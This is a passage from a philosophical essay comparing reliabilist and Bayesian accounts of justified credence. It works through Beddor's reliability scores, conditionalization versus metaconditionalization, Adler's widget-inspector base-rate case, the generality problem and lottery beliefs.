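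Tang argues that your ground determines the relevant cases, against the objection that they are the cases with the same proportion of red balls as the actual box. In Tang's example, you know that either 85% or 20% of the balls are red, and Tom, who is right 99% of the time, tells you that it is 20%. Your credence in drawing a red ball should be about 0.21, even if this is one of the rare occasions when Tom is wrong. If the actual box determined the relevant cases, the right credence would then be 0.85, which is implausible.

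This reply is convincing about Tom, but it may not show that the probability is indeterminate in Sturgeon's example. Suppose that, across all the situations in which people have your ground, boxes with 82% red balls are much more common than boxes with 88%. The overall frequency of drawing a red ball would then be a single number, closer to 0.82. A reliabilist who cares about actual frequencies has some reason to call that number the right credence, even though you cannot find it out.

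## Deriving the Bayesian rules from reliability

Unlike Dunn, Tang and Pettigrew, Beddor wants a reliabilist theory of credences that explains why the Bayesian rules are worth following. In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, he argues that reliabilism and Bayesianism share an ideal, because the most reliable credences a person could start with are coherent, and someone who starts with them will often do best to conditionalize. He finds it puzzling that the two theories have stayed so far apart, since proponents of both often say that truth or accuracy is the ultimate source of epistemic value.

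Beddor (2025) lists the paper in his CV among talks he gave that year in Helsinki and Bled. A search found no published replies to it, although other philosophers have written about several steps in its argument.

### Average accuracy in similar situations

Beddor starts from the analogy that accuracy is to a credence what truth is to a belief. A justified belief tends to be true across situations relevantly similar to the believer's, so a justified ur-prior should tend to be accurate across those situations. He defines the *reliability score* of a credence as its average accuracy across them.

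He measures accuracy as 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. His example has two similar situations, one rainy and one sunny, and two people with credences of 0.9 and 0.2 in rain. The last row is an addition.

| Credence in rain | Accuracy if rainy | Accuracy if sunny | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

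The credence of 0.2 is more reliable than 0.9 even if it happens to be raining, because the score depends on both situations. The credence of 0.5 does best. In general, if p is true in a fraction f of the similar situations, Pettigrew's formula for the expected Brier score, with f as the probability, gives:

reliability score of credence x = 1 − f(1 − f) − (x − f)²

The best credence is therefore always f. For example, if p is true in three quarters of the situations, the best credence is 0.75, with a score of about 0.81.

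Beddor scores a whole set of credences by adding up their accuracy in each situation and averaging the totals. He says an ur-prior is justified only if its score is high enough, and suggests that "high enough" means the highest score the person can achieve on the topic.

### Why the most reliable credences are coherent

Beddor's first theorem identifies the set of credences with the highest score. It assumes that the number of similar situations is finite and that the measure of accuracy is *strictly proper*. A measure is strictly proper if every coherent set of credences has a higher expected accuracy than any other set when the coherent set's own credences are used to calculate both. The expected accuracy of a set is its average accuracy across the possible situations, weighted by the coherent set's credence in each situation. One minus the Brier score is strictly proper.

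Suppose there are N similar situations. The *uniform distribution* over them gives each one a credence of 1/N and gives every other situation a credence of 0. The proof has three steps:

1. To find how accurate the uniform distribution expects some set of credences to be, we multiply the set's accuracy in each similar situation by 1/N and add up the results.
2. This sum is just the average accuracy of the set across the similar situations, which is its reliability score.
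3. Because the measure is strictly proper, the uniform distribution expects itself to be more accurate than any other set. It therefore has the highest reliability score, and no other set ties with it.

The uniform distribution is coherent, so no incoherent set of credences is maximally reliable. The accuracy-dominance theorem leads to the same conclusion, because a set of credences that is more accurate than another in every possible situation must also have higher average accuracy across the similar situations.

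A single credence can still score perfectly when the person who has it is incoherent. Beddor's "incoherent Ina" has a credence of 1 in p and 0.1 in not-p, and p is true in every similar situation. Her credence in p gets the maximum score of 1. Her credence in not-p scores 0.99, but would have scored 1 if she had been coherent and given not-p a credence of 0.

The theorem supports coherence less strongly than it may seem to, because it implies that every coherent set of credences except the uniform distribution also falls short of the ideal, some by much more than Ina's. Ira, for example, is coherent, but his certainty that the moon is cheese scores 0.

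### An answer to the problem of the priors

Beddor's answer to the problem of the priors is based on Ira's low score. The moon is not made of cheese in any situation much like ours, so Ira's ur-prior is very unreliable. Lowering his credence to 0.99 would satisfy the regularity requirement but raise his score only to 0.02. His expectation that green emeralds will run out also does badly if, in most similar situations, they don't.

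The theory treats Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction in the same way. Goodman called an object "grue" if it is green and we have observed it by a certain time, or if it is blue and we haven't. All the emeralds we have seen so far are both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about the next one. Beddor says a high prior that the next emerald is grue is unreliable, because unobserved emeralds are mostly green in worlds like ours.

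Beddor's answer also revives a limited principle of indifference, on which the ideal prior is spread evenly over only the similar situations. If our senses are reliable in all of these, the prior gives no credence to our being victims of a demon, so indifference no longer leads to scepticism. Beddor also explains his requirement in a single way, by saying that it promotes accuracy, while other objective Bayesians have to justify a list of separate rules.

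Oddly, though, if the moon is rock in every similar situation, the ideal prior assigns this probability 1 before any evidence at all. Someone born with that certainty would score 1, higher than someone who kept an open mind until she had heard some astronomy. Beddor condemns Ira's dogmatism because it is inaccurate, but most objective Bayesians would also object to dogmatism that happened to be right.

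Beddor considers a related case, in which a benevolent demon arranges for Ira's strange opinions to be true in his world and all nearby ones. One could accept that Ira's priors are then justified, and explain our reluctance to say so by the fact that we judge opinions by how accurate they would be in a world like ours. Or one could assess reliability only under normal conditions, which exclude demons. Beddor does not choose between these responses.

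### Scoring the way a person updates

Beddor does not score a person's later credences in the same way as her ur-priors, because this would penalize learning. Suppose that it is raining in half of the similar situations and that you start with a credence of 0.5. You look out of the window and it appears to be raining. Appearances like this are right 90% of the time, so you should raise your credence to 0.9. Yet this would lower your score across all the similar situations from 0.75 to 0.59. The method would also ignore how people reach their opinions. In another of Beddor's examples, two detectives both believe that the butler is guilty, one after studying the evidence and the other after flipping a coin.

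He therefore scores the process of updating. A process produces a set of credences in each situation, and its reliability score is the average accuracy of those credences. To compare some processes in the rain example, we can suppose that you look out in all the similar situations, and that it is dry in 90% of those where it appears dry.

| Updating process | Credence in rain if it appears rainy | Credence in rain if it appears dry | Reliability score |
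|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the view | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Trust the view completely | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Conditionalize | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 |

The *omniscient update*, which gives a credence of 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood whatever the person has learned, would score even higher. Nobody can follow it, so Beddor considers only *evidentially constant* processes, which produce the same credences whenever the person learns the same thing. He denies that this restriction is internalist, because Goldman also thought of a process as a function of its inputs.

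In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) proved that, under certain conditions, a person with coherent credences expects conditionalizing to be more accurate than any other process of updating them. In *Bayesian epistemology III*, Pettigrew (2012) gives a short proof of this result. Suppose that exactly one of several propositions is true, and that a person will learn that one and none of the others.

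1. Take any one of these propositions, e, and the credences she would have if she conditionalized on it. Since the measure is strictly proper, these credences expect themselves to be more accurate than any others.
2. They give no credence to situations where e is false, and they keep her old credences in the rest in the same proportions. So her old credences agree that, within the situations where e is true, no other response would be more accurate on average.
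3. The same is true of each proposition she might learn. A process that differs from conditionalization for one of them does worse there and no better elsewhere, so it does worse overall.

This is an internalist argument, because the averages use the person's own credences. Igor Douven has criticized arguments of this kind, and Pettigrew (2020) defends conditionalization against him on practical and epistemic grounds in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*. Beddor instead calculates expected accuracy using the uniform distribution over the similar situations, which makes it equal to the actual average accuracy. The theorem then implies that the most reliable evidentially constant process is to conditionalize the uniform distribution on what one learns. If the person's own prior is the uniform distribution, she should conditionalize that prior.

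The result depends on all of these conditions:

- The measure of accuracy is strictly proper.
- The number of similar situations is finite.
- The process is evidentially constant.
- The evidence is *factive*, so the person learns only truths.
- The evidence is *partitional*, so exactly one of the propositions she might learn is true in each situation.
- Her prior is maximally reliable.

### Unreliable priors and Norman's hunch

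Almost nobody has maximally reliable priors, but small errors do little harm. If your priors lead you to a credence of 0.91 in rain when 0.9 would be best, conditionalizing is still very nearly the most reliable process. But Ira's priors are so unreliable that conditionalizing them is a bad process. He would do better to conditionalize a prior that expects the future to resemble the past, though he will certainly disagree.

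Norman's case shows that the two standards can still differ widely. Suppose he is clairvoyant in all the similar situations, and his hunches are right in 99% of them. If his own credence that he has this power is one in a million, conditionalizing on his hunch leaves him, as before, with a credence of 0.02 that the President is in New York. Conditionalizing the uniform distribution would instead give him 0.99. So if he trusts his hunch despite his doubts, he breaks the Bayesian rule but updates in the most reliable way available to him.

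Beddor holds that a credence is justified if and only if it results from updating a justified prior in a permissible way. Norman's update seems permissible, but it is less clear whether his prior is justified. Suppose that, across the similar situations, the President is equally often in each of 50 cities. Then Norman's prior of 0.02 that the President is in New York was exactly right, but his prior of one in a million that he himself is clairvoyant scores almost 0. Beddor states his requirement on priors for both single credences and whole sets of them, and his definition could use either version.

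If the prior about New York is the only one that matters, Norman's belief is justified even though he should reject it by his own standards. If all his priors matter, his belief is unjustified because he was too sceptical about his power, which is nearly the opposite of BonJour's complaint. Beddor shows that a perfectly reliable person would also satisfy the Bayesian rules, but the two standards can still disagree about people who are less than perfectly reliable.

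*An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018) offers another way to criticize Norman. It shows that if a person plans to update her prior by any method other than conditionalization, a different prior and plan would together have higher total accuracy in every possible situation. They would also have higher average accuracy across any set of similar situations, so a reliabilist has reason to care about this result. But Norman could improve his accuracy by becoming more confident of his power, so the argument does not imply that he should give up his hunch.

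### Evidence that is false or not transparent

Beddor thinks it is fairly harmless to assume that evidence is factive, since anyone who values truth should find it attractive. Rescorla (2016), in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, argues instead that versions of conditionalization that allow a person to conditionalize on something false provide a better foundation for using Bayesian theory in philosophy and science.

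If evidence can be false, conditionalizing may not be the most reliable process. Suppose that when people take in "it is raining" as evidence, it is raining only 90% of the time. Conditionalizing makes them certain that it is raining, which scores 0.90 on average in those situations, but a credence of 0.9 would score 0.91.

The assumption that evidence is partitional is more controversial. Together with factivity, it implies that a person learns a proposition exactly when it is true. Her evidence is then *transparent*, meaning that whenever she learns something, she can be certain that she has learned it. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, argues that this often fails. You might turn on the radio and learn that it is raining in Singapore. But it could be raining there without your learning it if the radio produced only static.

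One could reply that what you really learn is that you had an experience of hearing a report. Schoenfield answers that a person can fail to notice features of her own experience, such as the reporter's accent. Young children also seem to learn things about the world without having a concept of their own experiences.

She proves that, in general, the process with the highest expected accuracy is conditionalizing on the proposition that one has *learned* p, instead of on p itself. Beddor calls this "metaconditionalization". The two processes are the same if evidence is factive and partitional, but otherwise they can differ.

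In an example with invented figures, it is raining in Singapore in five of ten similar situations. In four of those five, a listener learns from the radio that it is raining. In the other six situations, she learns nothing. Conditionalizing and metaconditionalizing both make her certain of rain when she learns of it. When she learns nothing, conditionalizing leaves her credence at 0.5, while metaconditionalizing lowers it to 1/6, because it is raining in only one of those six situations. Her reliability score is 0.85 if she conditionalizes and 0.92 if she metaconditionalizes.

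Schoenfield's theorem also holds for the uniform distribution, so a reliabilist apparently has to recommend metaconditionalization. But this rule requires people to be certain of what they have and haven't learned, even if they have no reason to suspect it. If the listener noticed the silence, she could conditionalize on that, but metaconditionalization requires her to respond to the silence even if she didn't notice it.

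Aaron Bronfman suggested considering only processes that a person can competently carry out. Schoenfield replies that people can be wrong about their abilities. Suppose a mother reasonably but wrongly thinks she will never be able to judge her child's football skills fairly. If we consider only the processes she thinks she can carry out, it would be rational for her to be certain that her child is the best player on the team, even when she can see that he is mediocre. If we instead consider the processes she can actually carry out, she may have no way of knowing which they are. Schoenfield adds that metaconditionalization, like conditionalization, is just an operation on what one has learned, so it is hard to see why an ideal reasoner could not perform it.

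Meehan and Zhang proposed a different restriction in 2025. Roughly, they require that a person's response to learning p not depend on which situation she learned it in or on what else she might have learned. Metaconditionalization violates this requirement because, for example, the listener's response to learning nothing depends on whether she might have learned about the rain. Meehan and Zhang show that, among the processes that meet the requirement, conditionalization has the highest *total* expected accuracy across all learning situations, including ones where evidence is not transparent.

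Beddor points out that a reliabilist can adapt this result too, but it is less clear that they should. The total includes learning situations very different from the listener's. In the listener's situation, metaconditionalizing is more reliable, and reliabilists normally care about how a process does in situations like the believer's. To defend conditionalization, they would have to say that metaconditionalization is not really available to the listener. That seems plausible, but it is a claim about human abilities that the theorem doesn't establish.

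### Which situations count, and how to count them

Beddor leaves open whether the similar situations are those near the believer's own or those with normal conditions. As with Hughes's account of rationality, the verdict on Vicki, the woman in the vat, depends on this choice. So does the verdict on Norman. If a normal situation is one where nobody is clairvoyant, the ideal prior gives clairvoyance no credence, and Norman should treat his hunch as a guess.

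Even when we know which situations count, we need to know how much weight to give each. Suppose we divide the rainy situation in Beddor's example into a windy one and a calm one. Two out of three situations are now rainy, and the best credence in rain rises from 0.5 to 0.67. This looks like the problem the principle of indifference had with different ways of dividing the possibilities.

Beddor argues that his theory avoids the problem by using the most fine-grained division. A situation is a complete way for the world to be, so we cannot divide it further. But there seem to be infinitely many such ways, and if so, we cannot find proportions by counting them. In the earlier example of the square, the proportion of situations with sides shorter than 2 centimetres would again be 1/3 or 1/5, depending on whether we weight lengths or areas evenly.

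In a footnote, Beddor describes a version of his theory that weights each situation by how close or normal it is. The most reliable prior then matches these weights exactly. This avoids counting, but we would need to know the right weights to know the right prior, so the problem of the priors becomes a problem about weights. Beddor can say that facts about the world determine the weights, whether or not anyone knows them. But it is doubtful that facts about closeness or normality are precise enough to determine them.

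Leitgeb and Pettigrew's *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* (2010) gives a similar derivation. It starts from the rule that a person should minimize her total inaccuracy across all the worlds that are possible as far as she knows, and it also arrives at a uniform distribution. Leitgeb and Pettigrew concede that the result follows "a bit too easily", since adding up inaccuracy without weights treats all the worlds equally from the start. They reply that the rule does not presuppose a uniform prior, because it describes the goal of someone who has no credences yet. They still offer the argument only tentatively, and allow that a person may prefer another prior so that she can learn from experience. Beddor's version has an advantage here, because it leaves out worlds where experience would mislead us, but it relies on equal weights in much the same way.

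Another difficulty arises if a person learns something that is true in none of the similar situations. The ideal prior gives it a credence of 0, so conditionalizing on it would mean dividing by zero. Leitgeb and Pettigrew note that the rule doesn't cover such cases, and Beddor does not discuss them. If the similar situations are the nearby ones, this can't happen with factive evidence, because the person's own situation is one of them and what she learns is true there. But it can happen if only normal situations count. Suppose Vicki wakes up and sees the vat. No normal situation contains a vat like hers, so she can't use the ideal prior to work out how to respond to this important discovery. Giving abnormal situations small positive weights would solve this, provided we had a way to choose the weights.

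### A bar that depends on ability

Beddor sets the standard at the highest score a person can achieve because he does not want to condemn people for ordinary limitations. Someone who can't see all the logical consequences of her opinions may be incoherent and still have justified priors. Conditionalizing also takes a lot of computation, and psychologists have found that people often use rough shortcuts instead. If a shortcut is the most reliable process a person can use, her credences can be justified, though they are not ideal.

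This standard seems too lenient towards people with stubborn delusions. Suppose Ira can't help being certain that the moon is made of cheese. His score of 0 is the highest he can achieve, so he meets the standard. Christensen's itching clairvoyant might meet it in the same way, although Christensen considers him blameless but not justified.

The standard may also be too high for sensible people. Grace, who began with a credence of 0.5 that the first emerald would be green, scores 0.75 if it is green in every similar situation. She could have scored 1 by being certain, for no reason, that it would be green. If she was able to do that, her open-minded prior is unjustified. Beddor could say that a lucky guess does not count as an ability. But without evidence, nobody could match the facts except by luck or by being born with the right tendencies, so it would then be hard to say what score Grace,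 or Ira, was able to achieve.

A fixed bar would not work either. If p is true in half of the similar situations, no credence in it can score more than 0.75, so a bar of 0.8 would rule out even the best one. It would be better to measure how far a credence falls below the best possible score on the same topic. This shortfall is (x − f)², the last part of the formula for reliability scores. It is 1 for Ira's certainty about the moon and 0.0001 for a credence of 0.91 in rain when 0.9 would be best. A limit on the shortfall would rule out Ira's certainty whether or not he can avoid it, but it would not help Grace, whose shortfall is 0.25.

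### Where the scoring rule comes from

Every step from reliability to the Bayesian rules uses a strictly proper measure of accuracy, and the conclusions change without one. If we measured inaccuracy by plain distance from the truth, for example, the most reliable response would be to become certain of anything that is true in more than half of the similar situations.

Beddor acknowledges that the usual argument for strictly proper measures is internalist. If other credences had higher expected accuracy by your own lights, your credences would undermine themselves, because you would have reason to give them up. He accepts this argument and says that justification can have an internalist part, which requires us to maximize expected accuracy by our own lights, and an externalist part, which requires our credences to tend to be accurate in fact.

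This is a reasonable position, but it makes the result less surprising. Reliabilists who reject internalism entirely could refuse to use a strictly proper measure, and Beddor's argument would then give them no reason to be coherent. They might instead borrow Ramsey's idea that a credence should guide action well over many similar cases. If p is true in 70% of cases, a credence of 0.7 leads someone to pay up to 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 if p is true, which is the bet's average value. A credence of 1 leads her to pay up to $1 and lose money on average. This argument depends on actual frequencies, not on her expectations. But it values credences for their practical use, while Beddor wanted to derive the Bayesian rules from accuracy alone.

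Even with a strictly proper measure, the theorems are about averages, and conditionalizing on a truth can make a person less accurate in a particular case. Suppose someone has credences of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 in three possibilities, and the first is true. She learns that the third is false, so her credences become about 0.18, 0.82 and 0. Her total Brier score rises from 1.22 to 1.34, because most of the credence she removed from one falsehood went to another. Schwarz discusses such cases, which Don Fallis and Peter Lewis have used to criticize the Brier score, and replies that conditionalizing never increases inaccuracy if the world is as we should mostly expect it to be. A reliabilist can't rely on that reply alone, because she also needs the world to be that way in most situations like ours.

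## Base rates and how finely a process is described

A process that produces mostly true beliefs overall can still produce mostly false beliefs of one particular kind. Reliabilists usually assess a process by its average accuracy across all the beliefs it produces, while a person who conditionalizes considers the particular output in front of her. A belief can therefore meet one standard and fail the other, even when the believer knows all the relevant frequencies.

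Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, describes a factory in which exactly one widget in every 1,000 is defective. Smith and Jones both know this and have to decide which widgets are OK. Smith plays a video game and stamps every widget "OK" without looking, so he is right 99.9% of the time. Jones carefully tests each widget with a detector that is hard to operate. She has a 0.3% chance of getting the wrong reading whether the widget is good or defective, so she is right 99.7% of the time.

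### What a "Defect" reading is worth

Suppose Jones tests a million widgets and the results match these probabilities exactly.

| Reading | Good widgets | Defective widgets | Correct readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "OK" | 996,003 | 3 | 99.9997% |
| "Defect" | 2,997 | 997 | 25% |
| Either | 999,000 | 1,000 | 99.7% |

Good widgets are so common that 0.3% of them is about three times as many as all the defective ones. When the detector reads "Defect", the widget is therefore probably good. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

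P(defective | "Defect") = 0.997 × 0.001 / (0.997 × 0.001 + 0.003 × 0.999) ≈ 0.25

Suppose Jones gets a "Defect" reading and believes the widget is defective. Her method is right 99.7% of the time, so a simple reliabilist theory implies her belief is justified. But her evidence, which includes the defect rate, supports a credence of only 0.25, so a Bayesian will call the belief irrational. Her mistake is *base-rate neglect*, ignoring how common something is when judging a particular case.

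Norman's expected reliability was far below his actual reliability, but if Jones knows the detector's error rate, her expected and actual reliability are both 99.7%. The two theories disagree about her only because they use different figures, one for all readings and the other for "Defect" readings. Goldman could reply that Jones has a defeater, since she could have worked out the 25% figure from what she knew. But if she couldn't do the arithmetic, that reasoning would not be available to her, and his condition would not apply.

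The problem also affects credences. Suppose Jones has a credence of 0.997 in whatever the detector indicates. If we count all her readings together, she is perfectly calibrated, yet she is less accurate than Smith.

| Method | Credence that the widget is good | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the detector | 0.999 | 0.0010 |
| Trust every reading equally | 0.997 after "OK", 0.003 after "Defect" | 0.0030 |
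| Conditionalize on the reading | 0.999997 after "OK", 0.75 after "Defect" | 0.00075 |

Adler assigns the last method to a third inspector, Brown, who combines the detector's reading with the defect rate. If Brown had to stamp every widget with the likelier verdict, he would stamp them all "OK", as Smith does. So Smith can safely offer to bet his manager, at even odds, that he is right whenever he and Jones disagree. They disagree only about widgets with a "Defect" reading, so he would win three quarters of the bets. But the detector is still useful. Comesaña, in *What Lottery Problem for Reliabilism?*, notes that Jones should throw away the widgets it flags if she wants to remove as many defective ones as possible. She can do this without believing that any particular one is defective.

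Base-rate neglect can also be part of a generally reliable habit outside factories. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people often judge what category someone belongs to by how well a description fits a stereotype, without considering how common the category is. Adler argues that this usually works in conversation, because speakers tend to describe people in ways typical of the category they have in mind. A reliabilist then seems committed to calling the resulting beliefs justified, even when the base rate should have changed the answer. Goldman allowed in 1986 that the habit might be quite reliable in general, even though it produces errors in some kinds of cases.

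### Is Smith justified?

Adler is mainly interested in a different problem for reliabilists, which is that Smith is more reliable than Jones but seems worse off. He argues that Jones can know that a widget is good by testing it, while Smith cannot know this by assuming it. He also thinks that Smith is justified in having a credence of 0.999 that the widget is good, but not in believing it outright. Adler points out that Smith's case differs from the clairvoyance cases because it is not unreasonable for Smith to rely on the defect rate.

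Adler explains the difference by saying that Smith's method guarantees one mistake in every 1,000 widgets, whereas Jones might get them all right. This doesn't seem to be the real difference. Suppose each widget had an independent 0.1% chance of being defective. Smith would then have a 37% chance of getting all 1,000 widgets in a batch right, while Jones would have only a 5% chance if her errors were also independent. Smith's method would no longer guarantee a mistake, but his belief about any one widget would seem no better than before.

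Adler also observes, more helpfully, that if a widget were defective, Smith would still believe it was good, but Jones almost certainly would not. Smith has learned nothing that distinguishes the widget in front of him from the defective one in its batch.

A Bayesian should say that Smith's credence of 0.999 is exactly right on his evidence. If belief requires a credence of only 0.9, he may also believe that each widget is good, though he knows that one of these 1,000 beliefs is false. We can criticize him for not using the detector, which would improve his average Brier score from 0.0010 to 0.00075, but that is a fault in how he does his job. Conditionalization is a rule for responding to the evidence one has, and it does not require collecting more.

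Comesaña wonders whether we think poorly of Smith partly because of the consequences, since Smith ships every defective widget and Jones probably ships none. He asks whether Adler would judge Smith the same way if only one widget in 1,000 were good and Smith believed that each was defective, or if only one widget in a billion were defective.

He also denies that Smith is more reliable than Jones in the way that matters. When the detector reads "OK", both believe the widget is good. Smith's basis for this belief makes it 99.9% likely to be true, while Jones's makes it 99.9997% likely. Adler gives the same figure for Brown, who calculates it, but a reliabilist doesn't require the believer to calculate it.

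One could instead read the 0.3% error rate as meaning that only 99.7% of "OK" readings are correct. An "OK" reading would then make a widget slightly less likely to be good than it was before the test. In Comesaña's example, the detector would read "OK" for 99.9% of defective widgets and only 35% of good ones. Nobody who knew this would think that Jones was better justified than Smith.

Comesaña's reply is convincing if the process being assessed is "believing an 'OK' reading". If the process is "using the detector", Smith is still the more reliable of the two. Reliabilists therefore need to explain which description is right.

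### The generality problem

Goldman recognized that only a type of process can be reliable. But the events that led to Jones's belief belong to many types, and these can differ greatly in reliability.

| How Jones came to believe that the widget is defective | How often beliefs formed this way are true |
|---|---|
| By using the detector | 99.7% |
| By believing a "Defect" reading | 25% |
| By believing a "Defect" reading from a defective widget | 100% |

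Descriptions like the last one would make every true belief justified, so reliabilists must rule them out. The *generality problem* is the difficulty of finding a general rule for choosing the right type. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, illustrate it with a woman who looks out of her window and sees a maple tree. Her process can be described as vision, but also as identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, since the windowpane is solid. People are usually bad at identifying trees behind solid obstructions.

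Conee and Feldman require a solution to be principled, so that reliabilists don't just pick whichever type gives the verdict they want. The types it selects must also be reliable to a degree that plausibly matches how justified the beliefs are, and the solution must not rely on a hidden judgement about evidence. For example, a proposal with only two relevant types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", might give good verdicts, but it would in effect be evidentialism.

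They argue that neither common sense, nor science, nor the context of the conversation can supply a suitable rule. Making the types as narrow as possible doesn't help either. If a type includes the exact belief that results, then every way of coming to believe a mathematical truth is perfectly reliable, even guessing. They also imagine a man who identifies a tree as an elm by counting the notches on a leaf, dividing by six and getting nine, which he thinks is the magic number for elms. If only elms have leaves that look exactly like this one, a type that starts from that exact appearance and ends in the belief that the tree is an elm is highly reliable, even though his reasoning is silly.

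Some reliabilists are more hopeful. Beddor describes experiments by Martin Jönsson, who showed people clips from television crime dramas and asked how a character had come to believe something. For 12 of 16 clips, more than half of the participants used the same verb. Ratings of the reliability of the characters' methods also correlated strongly with other participants' ratings of how justified the beliefs were. Lyons has proposed that the relevant type is the mind's information-processing procedure, together with psychological factors that affect it, such as how the person allocates attention.

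Neither idea seems to lead to the right verdict on Jones. Most people would presumably say she came to believe the widget was defective by testing it. Her mental procedure, reading a display and believing it, is also much the same whichever word appears. Each description covers both "OK" and "Defect" readings, so under either one her process is 99.7% reliable.

### Believing something on the basis of evidence

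Comesaña (2006), in *A well-founded solution to the generality problem*, proposed that the relevant process type always has the form "believing p on the basis of evidence e". He thinks this is principled because every theory of justification must consider what a belief is based on in order to separate doxastic from propositional justification.

He later added that such a process is reliable if the probability of p given e is high enough, an idea he credits to Alston. This probability is objective, whatever the believer thinks it is. Jones's belief that a widget is good, based on an "OK" reading, has a probability of 0.999997 and is justified. Her belief that a widget is defective, based on a "Defect" reading, has a probability of 0.25 and is not justified.

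Bayesianism gives the same verdicts by the same calculation. Someone who learns e should conditionalize, and if her earlier credences matched the objective probabilities, her new credence in p will equal the probability of p given e. The reliabilist and Bayesian standards therefore nearly agree when we describe processes this finely.

Bayesianism and Comesaña's theory still differ when a person's credences do not match the objective probabilities. Suppose a new inspector has not heard about the defect rate and starts with a credence of 0.5 that any widget is defective. After a "Defect" reading, conditionalizing raises her credence that the widget is defective to 0.997. A Bayesian who accepts her prior will call her belief rational, but on Comesaña's theory it is unjustified because its objective probability is 0.25. If she moved to a factory where half the widgets were defective, the same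 belief would become justified, even if she noticed no difference.

Beddor objects that the generality problem returns when we ask how to describe the evidence. The woman at the window might base her belief on a visual experience, a visual experience of a maple, or a visual experience of a maple in good light, and each description gives a different type. If we instead use her exact experience in all its detail, the type could be reliable because of a detail that had nothing to do with why she formed her belief. For example, the experience might include a leaf with five lobes, which only maples have, when she doesn't know this and would have believed that the tree was a maple whatever the number of lobes.

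*Solving the Current Generality Problem* argues that a more fine-grained account of what it is to base a belief on something makes the problem easy to solve. For example, we might count a detail as part of the basis only if the person would have believed something else without it. The number of lobes would then be irrelevant to the woman's belief, while the word "Defect" would be part of the basis of Jones's. This seems a promising way to justify the narrower description of Jones's process.

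Beddor thinks the problem of how finely to describe a process affects everyone, because any theory has to say what a belief is based on. Bishop likewise argues that some version of it affects all plausible theories of justification. Bayesians have less trouble with it when they assess credences, because their rule requires a person to conditionalize on exactly what she has learned, not on a broader description such as "the detector gave a reading". But she then needs a credence in p given that specific evidence, and whether that credence is reasonable depends on her priors.

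### Which probabilities?

Comesaña has since changed his mind about using objective probabilities. Comesaña's *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism?* gives an example in which you see a leaf of a certain shape, and some proportion of leaves with this shape come from oaks. You know nothing about oaks, but because of the leaf's shape, your credence that it came from an oak happens to equal that proportion. Your credence matches the objective probability given your evidence only by luck, so Comesaña denies that it is justified.

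A reliabilist might answer that you haven't really based your credence on the leaf's shape, because you don't appreciate the connection between the shape and oaks. Comesaña replies that merely believing in the connection would not help, and that you would have to be justified in believing in it. We can then ask what justifies *that* belief. At some point a piece of evidence must justify a belief without any such appreciation, and the original problem arises again there.

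He also describes a world where evolution favours different colours within each species of bird. The more black ravens someone sees there, the lower the objective probability that all ravens are black. But a person who didn't know about this tendency would be irrational to become less confident that all ravens are black as she saw more black ones. Comesaña concludes that people should match their credences to such regularities only after learning about them, and that a theory of justification has to explain how they can do so.

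He therefore replaces objective frequencies with evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly evidence supports a proposition. These probabilities are the same in every possible world, and they determine what credence a person should have before she has any evidence. An objective Bayesian would call this a theory of the correct ur-prior. Reliabilism and Bayesianism now agree almost completely, but only because this version of reliabilism is a form of objective Bayesianism.

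The drawback is that justification no longer reduces to facts we can describe without terms like "support" or "reasonable". Comesaña accepts this and says that the theory is neither evidentialist nor reliabilist in important respects. The theory also avoids BonJour's objection, but rather trivially, because if Norman's evidence does not justify his belief, then the belief's evidential probability is by definition too low. This looks like the hidden judgement about evidence that Conee and Feldman warned against.

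Reliabilists who want to keep the reduction would do better to keep the narrow types and the objective probabilities. They can then explain what is wrong with Jones's belief, but they must accept that the lucky guess about the oak is justified. They also have a problem with Norman. Comesaña once argued that Norman is unjustified because he bases his belief on no evidence. But Beddor points out that clairvoyant hunches might come with a distinctive feeling or image, which would seem to count as evidence. The probability that the President is in New York given that experience could be as high as we like.

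### Lottery tickets

Smith's beliefs resemble the belief that a ticket in a large, fair lottery will lose. If there are a million tickets and one winner, a person who believes this about her ticket has a 99.9999% chance of being right. Adding tickets brings this chance as close to 100% as we like, but she still has no information that distinguishes her ticket from the winner. Most philosophers deny that she knows her ticket will lose. Adler also denies that she is justified in believing it outright, and notes that it would be wrong for her to assert it flatly.

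Her belief is reliably formed and her credence is high, so a reliabilist and a Bayesian who accepts a threshold for belief will both approve of it. Both also face the conjunction problem if she believes of each ticket that it will lose, since she knows that one will win. Comesaña adds that many philosophers think lottery beliefs are justified even though they are not knowledge, so a theory that implies this is not obviously mistaken.

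Comesaña suggests that reliabilists who agree with Adler require the evidence to make the proposition more likely. We can measure the increase by the difference in probability or by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the proposition is true than if it is false.

| Belief and evidence | Probability given the evidence | Rise in probability | Likelihood ratio |
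|---|---|---|---|
| Smith: good, because of the defect rate | 0.999 | 0 | 1 |
| Jones: good, because of an "OK" reading | 0.999997 | 0.000997 | 332 |
| Jones: defective, because of a "Defect" reading | 0.25 | 0.249 | 332 |

Both measures exclude Smith's belief, but neither is enough by itself. Jones's belief in a defect has the largest rise in probability and the same likelihood ratio as her belief that a widget is good, yet it is probably false. Comesaña would therefore require a larger rise when the final probability is lower, for instance a rise greater than 1 minus the final probability. After an "OK" reading, the rise would have to exceed 0.000003, and Jones's belief that the widget is good easily meets this requirement. After a "Defect" reading, it would have to exceed 0.75, and her belief in a defect does not meet it. It might be simpler to require both a high probability and some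 evidence that raises it. Bayesians could adopt the same requirement for outright belief, so it would not favour either theory.

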